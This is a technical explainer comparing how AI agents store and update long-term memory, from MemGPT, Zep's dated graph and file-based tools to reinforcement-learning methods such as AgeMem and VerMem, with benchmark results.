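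A second test better shows the effect on quality. Mason took 18 long sessions, removed old tool results from one copy of each, and had a model continue both copies. Three model judges compared each pair, giving 54 verdicts. They preferred the shortened version in 37% of verdicts and the full version in 28%, and called the rest ties. But in two of the 18 sessions, the model with the shortened history produced nothing because the user's next message referred to something in a removed result. All of Mason's recorded sessions come from one heavy user of one coding agent.

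Over one 88-turn session, Pichay reduced the total input from 8.6 million tokens to 4.8 million. But removing text doesn't create a memory that is useful in a different conversation. Pichay keeps the original text it removes for the current session, and Mason has designed a store that lasts between sessions but has not yet tested it.

### How does ChatGPT write its memory in late 2026?

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, describes two versions of the feature. In the newer version, called improved memory, a background process continually updates a broad summary of relevant information about the user. The older version keeps a list of separate saved memories. Users who have access to both can switch between them.

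ChatGPT saves a detail as a memory when the user explicitly asks it to, or when the detail seems useful. The model writes these memories itself while doing the task, and it can be unreliable. In a 2025 test, Chhikara and colleagues gave ChatGPT whole conversations and asked it to create memories with timestamps, but most of the memories it wrote had no timestamp. Chhikara and colleagues develop Mem0, which competes with OpenAI's memory feature, but it is easy to check whether a memory has a timestamp.

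ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files, custom instructions and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches the user's history only when that is likely to help. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the answering model or a separate program decides when to search. It also doesn't describe the steps of the background process, which could contain a pipeline like Mem0's.

ChatGPT therefore uses a background memory agent, but the acting model also writes some memories. Users can correct the summary or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any other source that contains it. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history.

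Some users preferred the explicit list because they wanted the agent's memory to contain exactly what they put there. One contributor to *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. A saved instruction stays the same until someone changes it, whereas a background process may reword it or leave it out. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

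### What does each arrangement cost?

The designs differ mainly in how long the user waits, how soon a new entry is available, and how much information the writer has when it writes.

| Who decides | Delay before the reply | When new information is available | What the decision can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Often one extra model run | In the next call, if saved to a memory block | The current task and everything in the window |
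| Background memory agent | None | After the background process has run | Many conversations, but not the next question |
| Fixed pipeline | None, if it runs separately from the reply | After processing finishes | The new messages and some context |
| Surrounding software | Very little | Immediately, since it keeps the originals | Age, size and earlier page faults |

An extra call to the acting agent can be expensive in a long session. In the coding sessions that Mason measured, the average call had 82,061 input tokens and 88 output tokens, so an extra call to save one sentence would process about 82,000 tokens, though most would come from the provider's cache. The original Mem0 prompt contained only a summary and twelve messages, which would total about 600 tokens at MemGPT's estimate of 50 per message. But Mem0 makes its calls after every exchange, even when there is nothing worth saving.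 A pipeline like Mem0 is therefore likely to be cheaper per exchange in long coding sessions, while an acting agent that rarely saves anything may be cheaper in short chats.

Edits can also invalidate cached input. When the model in one of Mason's sessions replaced 12 turns with a one-sentence summary, the cached share of its input fell from 100% to 25% for one turn, and the provider had to reprocess about 105,000 tokens. Mason recommends making such changes in batches. A background agent can do this easily because it works when nobody is waiting for a reply.

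Working in the background adds a delay, so the user may ask about something before the agent has processed it. Chhikara and colleagues found that Zep, a competitor's product, often failed to retrieve facts they had just added, but that the same searches did considerably better several hours later. An agent that wrote the same fact to working context would have it in the next call.

Another argument for taking memory work away from the acting agent is that a model may be worse at fixing a bug or comforting a user if it also has to maintain notes, and its notes may be worse too. Mem0 similarly argues that its simpler extraction step lets the model concentrate on understanding the new messages, because it doesn't have to compare them with old entries. This is plausible, but neither the sleep-time experiments nor Mem0's published comparisons separately measure the effect of dividing the model's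 attention.

None of these arrangements makes it possible to know which facts will matter later. The acting agent can select what matters to the current task, but that may be a poor guide to next month's questions. A background agent that reviews the history later can identify a passing remark from March that became important in May. It still has to predict future questions, and Lin and colleagues found that its work helps less when those are hard to predict. A wrong prediction does less harm if the original text is kept.

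## What form do the entries take, and how are they changed?

Agents store entries as lines in a block of text, linked notes, dated facts in a graph, or ordinary files. When a fact changes, some systems overwrite the old version, while others keep it with a date or in a version history.

An invented example makes the forms easier to compare. On January 12, 2026, a user named Dana tells an assistant, "I work for Acme." On June 15 Dana writes, "I started at Borealis two weeks ago." If asked where Dana works now, the assistant should answer Borealis, and ideally it could also say where Dana worked in March.

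### Text blocks

With MemGPT, the model would probably save the first message by calling `core_memory_append`, which adds a line such as "Works at Acme" to working context. In June it could append "Works at Borealis" and keep both lines, or it could call `core_memory_replace` to replace the old line with the new one. Neither tool adds a date, so working context contains one only if the model writes it.

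After a replacement, the block no longer mentions Acme, but recall storage still has Dana's January message. It should also have the tool call, with both the old line and the new one. A model could search for that call and work out what the block used to contain, but MemGPT has no tool for restoring an earlier version.

### Is it a problem to keep the old version?

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) used 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, including people's employers and sports teams. Murshed turned each fact into a series of statements and then asked for the current value. In one example, the cyclist Peter Sagan moved from the team Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies, and statements about either team match a question about his current team roughly equally well. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the 468 questions.

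Murshed then compared two stores that returned the same statement first for every question. One had overwritten the old versions, while the other had kept them, so old versions could still appear lower in the five results the answering model received.

| Answering model | Dates shown? | Correct, old versions overwritten | Correct, old versions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 98.3% | 32.7% |
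| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 97.2% | 95.7% |

Old versions did a lot of harm when entries had no dates, but very little when they did. The order of the results also mattered. In a related comparison without dates, Qwen2.5 did about 23 points worse with the top results sorted by recency than with plain similarity search, but about 14 points better when Murshed reversed the sorted order.

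Murshed did not test MemGPT, and the test statements came from templates, so real conversations may give different results. But two undated lines about Dana's employer could cause the same confusion. Mem0's switch to adding entries without overwriting old ones carries a similar risk. The add-only release that Murshed tested returned no dates showing when each fact was true, and Qwen2.5 answered 62.7% of questions correctly from its output.

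### Linked notes

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, borrowed from the Zettelkasten, a method of note-taking in which each card contains one idea and refers to related cards. An A-MEM note *m* has seven parts:

*m* = {*c*, *t*, *K*, *G*, *X*, *e*, *L*}

The program records the original message *c* and its time *t*. A model writes the keywords *K*, the tags *G* and a one-sentence description *X*, which the paper calls context. An embedding model turns the message, keywords, tags and description into a vector *e*. *L* lists the note's links to other notes.

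When a new note arrives, the program finds the existing notes with the most similar vectors. A model decides which of them to link to the new note and whether to rewrite their descriptions and tags. Dana's June message could change the January note like this (the wording is invented):

| Part of the January note | Before June 15 | After June 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "I work for Acme." | "I work for Acme." |
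| Time | January 12, 2026 | January 12, 2026 |
| Description | Dana's current job | Dana's former job, before Borealis |
| Tags | career, current employer | career, past employer |
| Links | None | The note about Borealis |

Rewriting a note replaces its earlier description but keeps the original message, so a later reader can check the new description against the message. If Borealis were a second job and the model wrongly relabeled Acme as a former employer, the correct description would be lost, but the message would remain.

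Adding a note therefore takes more work than adding a line to a text block. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls per memory, one to write the new note and one to handle both the links and the rewriting.

Xu and colleagues tested the two features on LoCoMo, Maharana and colleagues' set of questions about long conversations. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of an answer's words that are correct with the share of the correct answer's words that it includes. With GPT-4o mini, adding links raised the score in all five question categories, and rewriting old notes raised it further. In the category the paper labels multi-hop, the score rose from 24.6 to 31.2 with links and to 45.9 with both.

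But the version with neither feature was surprisingly weak. In the single-hop category it scored 9.7, while the same model scored 25.0 with the whole conversation in its prompt. The full A-MEM scored 27.0, so much of the gain from the two features may only make up for a weak baseline. None of the five categories is specifically about facts that changed, so the results are little evidence of how A-MEM would handle cases like Dana's.

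### A graph with dates

Zep stores memory as a graph, in which nodes represent entities such as people and companies, and edges represent facts that connect them. It also keeps every original message as a node, with links to the entities it mentions. Rasmussen and colleagues describe how Graphiti, the software behind Zep, processes a message. For Dana's June message, the main steps would be:

1. A model reads the message, along with the four before it, and identifies the entities Dana and Borealis.
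2. The program looks for existing nodes with similar names or summaries, and a model decides whether either entity is already in the graph.
3. A model extracts the fact as an edge from Dana to Borealis, with a label such as WORKS_FOR.
4. A model works out the dates. The message is from June 15, so "two weeks ago" means June 1.
5. A model compares the new edge with related edges. If it finds that the new job contradicts the old one, the program sets the old edge's end date to the new edge's start date.

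The graph then contains both jobs:

| Fact | True from | True until | Added to the graph | Marked as outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana WORKS_FOR Acme | January 12 | June 1 | January 12 | June 15 |
| Dana WORKS_FOR Borealis | June 1 | | June 15 | |

Zep calls this a bi-temporal model because it records both when a fact was true and when the system learned of it. If the assistant addressed a letter to Dana at Acme on June 10, the first pair of dates would show that Dana had already left, and the second that the assistant could not have known. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* describes the aim as answering what is true now, what was true earlier, and why.

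Some of these dates are guesses. Dana never mentioned starting at Acme on January 12. The model used the message's date, as Zep's prompt instructs for facts in the present tense, so the graph doesn't show where Dana worked in December. If Dana left Acme in April and took a month off without telling the assistant, the graph would still show the job lasting until June. The model also has to judge whether two facts conflict, since a person can have two employers at once.

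The dates help only if the search uses them or the answering model sees them. Murshed ran Graphiti on 150 facts, with Qwen2.5 building the graph, and found that it correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts. But its default search ignored those marks:

| Search method | Current fact ranked first | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search, no graph | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Graphiti's default search | 34.7% | 59.3% |
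| Graphiti, with currently valid facts first | 83.3% | 89.3% |

Zep's commercial service may avoid this problem, because the prompt template in its paper includes a date range for each fact. The company's own results on changed facts are mixed. Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a benchmark with chat histories averaging 115,000 tokens. On its questions about updated information, GPT-4o answered 83.3% correctly with Zep and 78.2% with the full history. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with Zep, at 74.4% compared with 76.9%.

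Turning messages into edges also loses their wording. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports a test of Graphiti on 385 difficult cases about replacing and forgetting facts. Graphiti did best on facts with a time qualifier, passing 24% of those cases, and passed 3% of cases that combined several facts. The comparison system, which kept the raw text, scored between 82% and 100% in most categories but failed every case that combined facts. Graphiti stores the original messages, but the search in this test returned only the facts that a model had extracted from them.

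### A directory of files

Anthropic released a memory tool for its Claude models in September 2025. The tool lets a model manage a directory of files called `/memories`. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation lists six commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `view` | Lists a directory, or shows all or part of a file |
| `create` | Creates a file |
| `str_replace` | Replaces one exact piece of text with another |
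| `insert` | Adds text after a given line |
| `delete` | Deletes a file or directory |
| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or directory |

The model could record Dana's new job by using `str_replace` to change "Employer: Acme" to "Employer: Borealis". This is almost the same operation as MemGPT's `core_memory_replace`, except when the old text occurs more than once. MemGPT's tool changes every occurrence, while Anthropic recommends changing nothing and returning an error that lists the matching lines.

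The developer stores the files, not Anthropic. Claude only requests an operation, and the developer's application carries it out, which could use a disk, a database or encrypted files. After the replacement, the record of the old employer is lost unless the application keeps copies. The commands closely resemble those of a text editor tool that Anthropic had released six months earlier. That tool also had an `undo_edit` command, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic API*, but the memory tool has no equivalent.

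It has no search command either. The model sees a list of files up to two levels deep, with their sizes, and has to choose which ones to read based on their names. This works well for a directory with 20 clearly named files, but less well for one with thousands, unless the developer adds a search tool.

When a developer turns on the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the model to view its memory directory "before doing anything else" and to assume that its context window could be reset at any moment. MemGPT instead warns the model only when the window is filling up. Anthropic's approach encourages the model to save progress earlier, but it uses at least one tool call at the start of every task, even when the directory contains nothing relevant.

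Anthropic published one result for the memory tool, from an internal test in which agents carried out complex searches. Performance was 39% above the baseline with the memory tool and context editing, which clears old tool results from the window, and 29% above it with context editing alone. If both figures are relative gains, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29). Anthropic gave no result for the memory tool alone. The test involved remembering progress within a task, which is different from keeping track of a user's employer for months.

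### How does Claude Code keep its memory in late 2026?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds of memory, both stored in plain Markdown files. According to Anthropic, users write standing instructions in files named `CLAUDE.md`, while the model writes its own notes in a separate directory, a feature called auto memory. It saves four kinds of notes:

- the user's role, expertise and preferences
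- corrections the user has made and approaches the user has confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions
- where to find information outside the project

Claude Code doesn't save anything the model could learn by reading the code. Each memory has its own file, such as `user_role.md`, and `MEMORY.md` is an index of these files. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens the other files only as needed. At the MemGPT paper's rate of five characters per token, 25 kilobytes is about 5,000 tokens, roughly six times as large as MemGPT's two default sections combined.

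If the index grows past the limit, the software still saves the change but returns an error with an instruction to shorten the index, because the next conversation will not load anything past that point. The software records in each memory file when the model last wrote to it. That date helps a reader judge whether a note is outdated, though it doesn't show when the fact changed.

To record Dana's new job, the model would edit `user_role.md`. If the line in the index also mentioned Acme, the model would have to change that too, or every new conversation would start with the wrong employer. Each project has its own memory directory, so if Dana uses Claude Code on two projects and mentions the new job in only one, the notes for the other will still list Acme.

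The edited file doesn't preserve the old version. Transcripts of earlier sessions may still mention Acme, but Claude Code deletes them after a set period, while MemGPT keeps its message log indefinitely. Users can open, edit or delete any memory file with the `/memory` command.

### Files under version control

Letta introduced context repositories in February 2026 for Letta Code, its coding agent. They store an agent's memory in Git, the version-control system most programmers use for code. Letta now calls the system MemFS in its documentation, and all Letta agents now use it. The old memory blocks have become files, so the block labeled "persona" is now `persona.md`.

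Files at the top level of the directory are part of the system prompt on every turn, like MemGPT's working context. Other directories have their own `MEMORY.md` index and stay outside the context window until the agent opens them. The top-level index lists these directories, so their names have to show the agent where to look. In the original version, a folder called `system/` contained the files that were always in the prompt, and the agent could move files in or out of it as their importance changed.

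If Dana's employer is in the top-level file `human.md`, the agent edits the line and then commits the change, which saves a permanent snapshot with a short message. Git can then show what changed:

```
- Employer: Acme
+ Employer: Borealis (since June 1, 2026)
```

The current file contains only the new employer, so the old one can't confuse the model. But the commit history still has the old line, and the agent or a person can look it up. In Murshed's terms, the model reads from a store that overwrites old facts, while the repository keeps every version. This also makes it harder to erase something completely, because a line deleted from the current file remains in earlier commits.

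Git's history can't fully replace Zep's dates, because a commit records when the agent changed its memory, which in this case was June 15. Someone who used the commit dates to work out where Dana worked on June 10 would wrongly get Acme. The file has the right answer only because the agent wrote "since June 1" in it.

Git also lets several processes edit the memory at once. Each one gets a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, and merges its changes back later. Letta's background memory agents work this way, so they can reorganize files without blocking the main agent. When setting up a new agent, Letta Code can divide a user's old coding sessions among several subagents, each working in its own worktree.

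Git detects a conflict when two copies contain different changes to the same lines, but it doesn't check whether changes in different places contradict each other. One process could change Dana's employer from Acme to another company in `human.md` while another adds "Send Dana's invoices to Acme" to a different file. Git would merge the two changes without a warning.

Agents use ordinary file tools to list MemFS directories and search for words. MemFS has no vector search by default, but Letta offers an add-on with keyword search and optional search by meaning. A separate tool searches past conversations. The files can become disorganized, so Letta Code includes a routine that splits large files and merges duplicates, with a target of 15 to 25 focused files.

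### Are files enough?

Letta argues that files are simple, that people and agents already have tools for working with them, and that an agent can write scripts to process many at once. After Dana changes jobs, the agent can use a single command to find every file that mentions Acme, and correct the ones that need it. MemGPT's agent could not edit entries in archival storage, so it could not make such corrections there.

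Another argument for files is that models have already practiced the skills needed to manage a directory. Much of their training is on software tasks, which involve finding, reading and editing files. Anthropic's reuse of its text editor commands is consistent with this argument, as is Letta's test of a file-searching agent on LoCoMo. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic's published result doesn't separate the benefit of familiar commands from the benefit of having any memory at all.

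A graph is more useful than files when there are many facts and the answer depends on connections between them. Suppose Dana asks, "Do any of my old colleagues work for a Borealis client?" With files, the agent has to find the notes on each colleague, identify their current employers and check those against a list of clients. With a graph, a query can follow edges from Acme to the people who worked there, then to their current employers, and then to Borealis. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) presents joining several facts in one query as a main advantage of graphs. Zep's search does something similar by following edges from the entities in recent messages.

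But a graph search can only follow edges that a model extracted correctly. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* notes that many errors in graph memories now come from identifying entities rather than searching the graph. In Murshed's results, when later statements used short forms of names, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, Graphiti ranked the current fact first 64.0% of the time, down from 83.3%, even with valid facts placed first. In a separate test, a simpler system that overwrote old statements whose embeddings were similar to a new one's fell from 85.9% to 51.3%.

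Files have a similar weakness, since a search for "Acme" won't find a note that says only "Dana's old firm". Murshed did not test a directory of files, so these results don't show whether files or graphs handle such cases better. For a personal assistant that mostly needs facts about one user, a short file that is always in the prompt is probably enough. A graph makes more sense for a company tracking thousands of customers, their employers and their contracts, if its search takes the dates into account.

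| Form | How an entry changes | What remains of the old version | How the agent finds entries | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT's text blocks | The model adds a line or replaces exact text | Nothing in the block, but the message log has the original | No search needed, since the blocks are always in the prompt | Yes, as plain text |
| A-MEM's linked notes | A model rewrites the descriptions and tags of related notes | The original message, but not earlier descriptions | Similarity search and links | Yes, but related facts are spread across many notes |
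| Zep's graph | The program gives the old fact an end date and adds the new one | The old fact with its dates, and the original message | Similarity, keywords and connections in the graph | Individual facts are readable, but the whole graph needs special software |
| Anthropic's memory tool | The model replaces, inserts or deletes text, or deletes or renames files | Nothing, unless the developer's application keeps copies | Directory listings and file names | Yes, if the application stores ordinary text files |
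| Claude Code's auto memory | The model edits Markdown files | Nothing in the files, though recent transcripts may have it | An index in the prompt, then file tools | Yes, and users can edit the files directly |
| Letta's MemFS | The agent edits Markdown files and commits the changes | Every committed version | Files in the prompt, indexes and word search, with search by meaning as an add-on | Yes, including a line-by-line record of changes |

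## Can a model be trained to manage its memory?

Training can make a small model better at using memory tools than instructions alone can. In two studies from January 2026, trained models had average benchmark scores 8 to 9 points higher than the same models given the same tools and only a prompt. But most of the training tasks were short, and most of the tests emptied the memory after each task, so the results are weak evidence that training helps an agent manage notes it will need months later.

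### Why might a prompt not be enough?

MemGPT's instructions leave the model to decide which details to save. The model probably had little practice at this during training, because the harm from a bad decision appears only later. If an agent fails to record in March that a user's passport expires in August, nothing goes wrong until the user books a flight for September. *Mem-α*, a 2025 paper on training models to build memories, warns that a model working from instructions may not know what to store, how to organize it or when to update it.

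*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the LoCoMo conversations in which a speaker named Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later a second dog, Scout. Before training, the model managed the memory with Mem0's four operations, under a prompt that told it to delete anything a new fact contradicted. It treated the second dog as a contradiction, deleted both entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. After training, the model made a single update, and the entry mentioned both dogs.

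The trained model still made careless errors. In a second example, it classed cockroaches as reptiles, writing that a speaker was "allergic to most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches".

Researchers could train a model on thousands of messages labeled with the right decision, but Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to label every memory operation. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the result. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

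The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a progression from systems that rely on prompts, to systems that train some memory operations, to systems that train all of them together. AgeMem comes close to the last kind.

### How does AgeMem work?

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, introduced AgeMem, which trains one model to do a task and manage its memory at the same time. The model has six tools:

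| Tool | What it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | Long-term store | Creates an entry |
| UPDATE | Long-term store | Replaces the text of an entry the model has already retrieved |
| DELETE | Long-term store | Removes such an entry |
| RETRIEVE | Context window | Copies in the entries closest in meaning to a query, three by default |
| SUMMARY | Context window | Replaces all or the latest part of the conversation with a summary |
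| FILTER | Context window | Removes messages that resemble a description the model supplies |

Unlike MemGPT's model, AgeMem's can revise archival entries and choose which messages leave the queue. But AgeMem has no counterpart to MemGPT's working context, so its model has to search for anything it saved.

The training questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires several facts and comes with a list of those facts. Each training run has three stages:

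1. The program presents the facts in a casual conversation, and the model may save some of them.
2. The program clears the context window but keeps the long-term store. It then sends plausible but irrelevant messages, which the model can filter out or summarize.
3. The program asks the question, and the model has to retrieve what it saved and answer.

Clearing the context window forces the model to use its external memory. Otherwise it could answer from conversation left over from the first stage and never learn to save information.

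At the end of a run, the program calculates one reward:

*R* = *w*₁*R*(task) + *w*₂*R*(context) + *w*₃*R*(memory) + *P*

The weights *w* are adjustable, and Yu and colleagues describe the task reward as the dominant part. The terms are:

- *R*(task), a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives the answer, or −1 if there is no answer
- *R*(context), the average of three scores, for leaving part of the token budget unused, for trimming the context before it overflows, and for keeping key terms from the question
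- *R*(memory), the average of three scores, for the share of saved entries that a language model judges useful, for updating or deleting at least one entry, and for the relevance of the retrieved entries
- *P*, a penalty of −1 for taking too many turns and −0.5 for exceeding the token budget

If two of three saved entries are useful, the retrieved entries score 0.8 for relevance, and the model edits nothing, *R*(memory) is (0.67 + 0 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.49. A single pointless edit would raise it to 0.82, because any edit earns a score of 1. The judge that decides which entries are useful also sees the question and the correct answer, which the model didn't have when it saved the entries. Training this way is reasonable, but it works only on tasks where the researchers already know what the agent will need.

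### How does credit reach an early write?

The program calculates AgeMem's reward only after the last step, so training has to divide the credit among everything the model did. The method runs each task several times and compares each run's reward *r* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the group:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Every step in the run, including the first stage's writes, then receives the same *A*. When a run does better than average, training makes all its choices more likely, even the useless ones.

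This is a noisy way to teach saving, as an invented example shows. In session 1, a user tells an agent that her sister Mei is vegetarian. In session 5, she asks which of two restaurants to book for Mei, and only one has vegetarian dishes. During training, the agent goes through the five sessions four times. Each run's credit is its score minus the average of the four, without dividing by *σ*, to keep the arithmetic simple. The write check gives one extra point to a run that saved the fact.

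| Run | Session 1 | Session 5 | Answer score | Credit for the choice in session 1, answer only | Credit for the choice in session 1, with a write check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves the fact | Finds it and answers correctly | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | Saves the fact | Doesn't search and guesses wrong | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | Doesn't save it | Guesses right | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| D | Doesn't save it | Guesses wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

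When the reward depends only on the answer, saving the fact gets +0.5 in run A and −0.5 in run B, which average to zero. Not saving it also averages zero, so the model learns nothing about saving from these four runs. Over hundreds of runs, saving would score higher on average as long as it makes correct answers more common, but lucky guesses and failed searches slow the learning. With the write check, saving averages +0.5 and not saving averages −0.5, so even four runs push the model toward saving.

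The credit for each step also depends on which steps share the extra point. AgeMem adds its memory scores to the total for the run, and every step shares that total. In run B, the failure to search in session 5 would therefore get a credit of 0, because the extra point for the good write cancels out the wrong answer. If the training method applied the extra point only to the write, the failure to search would get −0.5.

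Yu and colleagues compared the full reward with a reward for the answer alone, using Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On HotpotQA, the untrained model scored 45.4 out of 100. Training with the answer reward alone raised this to 50.9, and training with the full reward raised it to 54.4. So the answer reward alone produced about 60% of the gain, without any direct check on the memory.

### What did AgeMem's training improve?

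The researchers trained AgeMem only on HotpotQA and then tested it there and on four simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments), PDDL (planning problems) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). These are the average scores over all five:

| System | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| Best of the other memory systems, all untrained | 37.1 (Mem0) | 45.7 (A-MEM) |
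| AgeMem's tools with only a prompt | 33.4 | 45.6 |
| AgeMem after training | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since the other systems had no training on HotpotQA. Training added 8.5 points for one model and 8.7 for the other. Tools can also hurt a small model's performance. With all six tools and no training, Qwen2.5 did worse on PDDL and BabyAI than it did with no memory.

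On HotpotQA, training raised the Qwen2.5 model's additions to memory from 0.92 to 1.64 per task and reduced its searches from 2.31 to 1.95. Yu and colleagues think the untrained model searched repeatedly to make up for poor notes. Updates and deletions remained rare, at 0.13 and 0.08 per task, despite the bonus for making them. HotpotQA's facts don't change during a task, so the model had little reason to correct old entries during training.

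The gains elsewhere are harder to attribute to better memory. Qwen3 improved by only one point on HotpotQA, the dataset it trained on, but by 11 points on ALFWorld and 15 on BabyAI. The model may have learned memory habits that transfer well. It may also have become better at producing valid tool calls or at working through many steps, which would help in a simulated house whether or not the model saved anything useful. A version trained on the same questions without memory tools would have helped separate these explanations, but neither the main comparison nor the component tests include one.

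### Other ways to reward a write

Memory-R1 came out five months before AgeMem and makes the credit problem easier by shortening the delay between a memory change and its reward. It trains one model to choose among Mem0's ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP operations, and another to answer questions from the resulting entries. For each turn of a conversation, the researchers prepared a temporary memory and any questions linked to that turn. The first model changes the memory, a fixed answering model answers a linked question, and the reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference. A write in session 1 can therefore be rewarded immediately instead of in session 5. The method requires questions to be matched to turns in advance, but it needed only 152 questions for training.

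With Llama 3.1 8B, Memory-R1 scored 62.7 on LoCoMo, according to a language-model judge, and the untrained Mem0 pipeline scored 45.7. Two other results make that 17-point gain less impressive as evidence for learning to write through reinforcement:

- A version that simply learned to imitate GPT-5's choices reached 58.8. With Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning beat imitation by only 0.4 points.
- When Yan and colleagues replaced the trained answering model with an untrained one, the score fell to 47.8. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from reading the entries better.

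Training can make a model much better at reading notes even when the notes stay the same. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram trained models to use a fixed set of notes, which raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. So a higher score after training doesn't show that a model writes better notes, unless the researchers test the writing separately.

VerMem applies the idea of scoring the write directly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Memory*, start from six tools much like AgeMem's and add a seventh, which restores earlier parts of the current task to the context window. During training, one verifier scores each memory operation for relevance, support in the evidence, progress on the task and accuracy. Another reviews the finished run. The credit for an operation is

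*A* = *A*(operation) + *A*(run) − *c*

where *c* is a cost for breaking a rule, such as writing something the evidence doesn't support. In the restaurant example, the write in run B could get positive credit from the first term while the failure to search got none. VerMem's real calculation differs from the example in comparing each operation with others of the same type, so an addition competes with other additions. The system uses the verifiers only during training, so they don't slow down the finished agent.

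With Qwen2.5 7B, VerMem averaged 48.0 on the five benchmarks that AgeMem used, compared with 42.0 for AgeMem. Sun and colleagues probably copied the scores for AgeMem and the older systems from the AgeMem paper instead of running the systems again, because the two papers' scores match to the second decimal on every benchmark. Differences in setup could therefore account for some of the gap. A more informative comparison is with their own control, the same system trained only on task results and rule violations. It scored 41.8, so the additional feedback raised the average by about 6 points.

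VerMem also keeps old entries. An update creates a new version, and a deletion only marks an entry as deleted, which should make a mistaken edit easier to undo. None of the reported component tests isolates the value of keeping old versions. The evaluation also empties the memory after every task, so an old version has little time to become useful.

*AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the same month as AgeMem, takes the opposite approach and rewards only the final result. It reduces memory management to four operations, which create, read, update and delete entries, and treats the store as part of a partly observed environment. At each step the model sees only the new text, a scratchpad entry that is always visible, and whatever its previous read operation returned, so it must act without knowing what is in entries it has never read. MemGPT's working context and archival storage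 put the model in a similar position, but AtomMem also trains the model to deal with it.

Training raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 50.3 to 58.8 across three sets of document questions and two sets of web research tasks. The training inputs were about 28,000 tokens long, but training also improved the model's results on inputs four times as long. As with AgeMem, the trained model wrote more and read less on the document questions. Its use of the four operations also changed with the conditions of the task, which suggests that it had learned to adapt to the task.

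But AtomMem's document tests leave out the hardest part of writing a memory, which is deciding what to save before knowing the question. The researchers gave the model the questions along with the documents and told it to remember whatever was relevant to them. An assistant that hears about Mei's diet in session 1 hasn't yet been asked the restaurant question.

### Learning when to use memory without retraining the model

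Developers who use a model through an API often can't change its parameters. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCon, a small controller that learns while the language model stays fixed. It sits between an agent and an existing memory system, and at each decision it chooses one of six operations: search, search again with a different query, insert a plan from an earlier success, merge entries, remove entries, or do nothing.

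The controller is a lookup table. Each row describes a situation using a few features, such as the type of goal, how many entries the memory has, and whether the agent has just repeated the same action. For situation *s*, the controller picks the operation *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*√(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the current estimate of how well operation *a* works in situation *s*. *N*(*s*) is the number of decisions made in that situation, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the controller chose that operation, and *c* sets how much the controller experiments. After 20 decisions, an operation it has tried twice gets a bonus of 1.22*c*, and one it has tried 18 times gets 0.41*c*. The controller therefore keeps testing rarely used operations until it has enough evidence to drop them. When a task ends, it raises or lowers its estimates according to whether the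 agent succeeded, and it changes the estimates for the latest decisions most.

Adding the controller to a memory system called G-Memory raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the agent software, and reduced input tokens by 10.9% to 24.1%. These gains are smaller than AgeMem's, but the controller needs no advance training and no extra model calls to choose an operation. The features that describe progress through a task never changed in the question-answering tests, so the controller had less to adapt to.

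Unlike in the tests of AgeMem, AtomMem and VerMem, memory in MemCon carries over from one task to the next. But a memory operation gets credit only for its effects within the same task. If merging entries in task 1 helps the agent in task 5, the merge gets no credit for that, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The controller also can't decide what an entry says, because the underlying memory system writes the entries.

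### Does an agent need a separate memory model?

In June 2026 Letta proposed training "memory models" that specialize in writing and organizing an agent's memory. A general-purpose model would do the tasks, reading text that the memory model had prepared. Training would have two loops. In the inner loop, the agent would work through a series of tasks and update its memory along the way. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning would adjust the memory model according to how well the agent did on the later tasks.

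Letta argues that doing a task can conflict with learning from it. Most current training rewards a coding agent only for fixing a bug, though a note about which parts of the codebase tend to break might be more useful over the next year. Letta also argues that models go out of date quickly, but the next model can use memories written in plain text, so writing them is a skill that should be trained in its own right.

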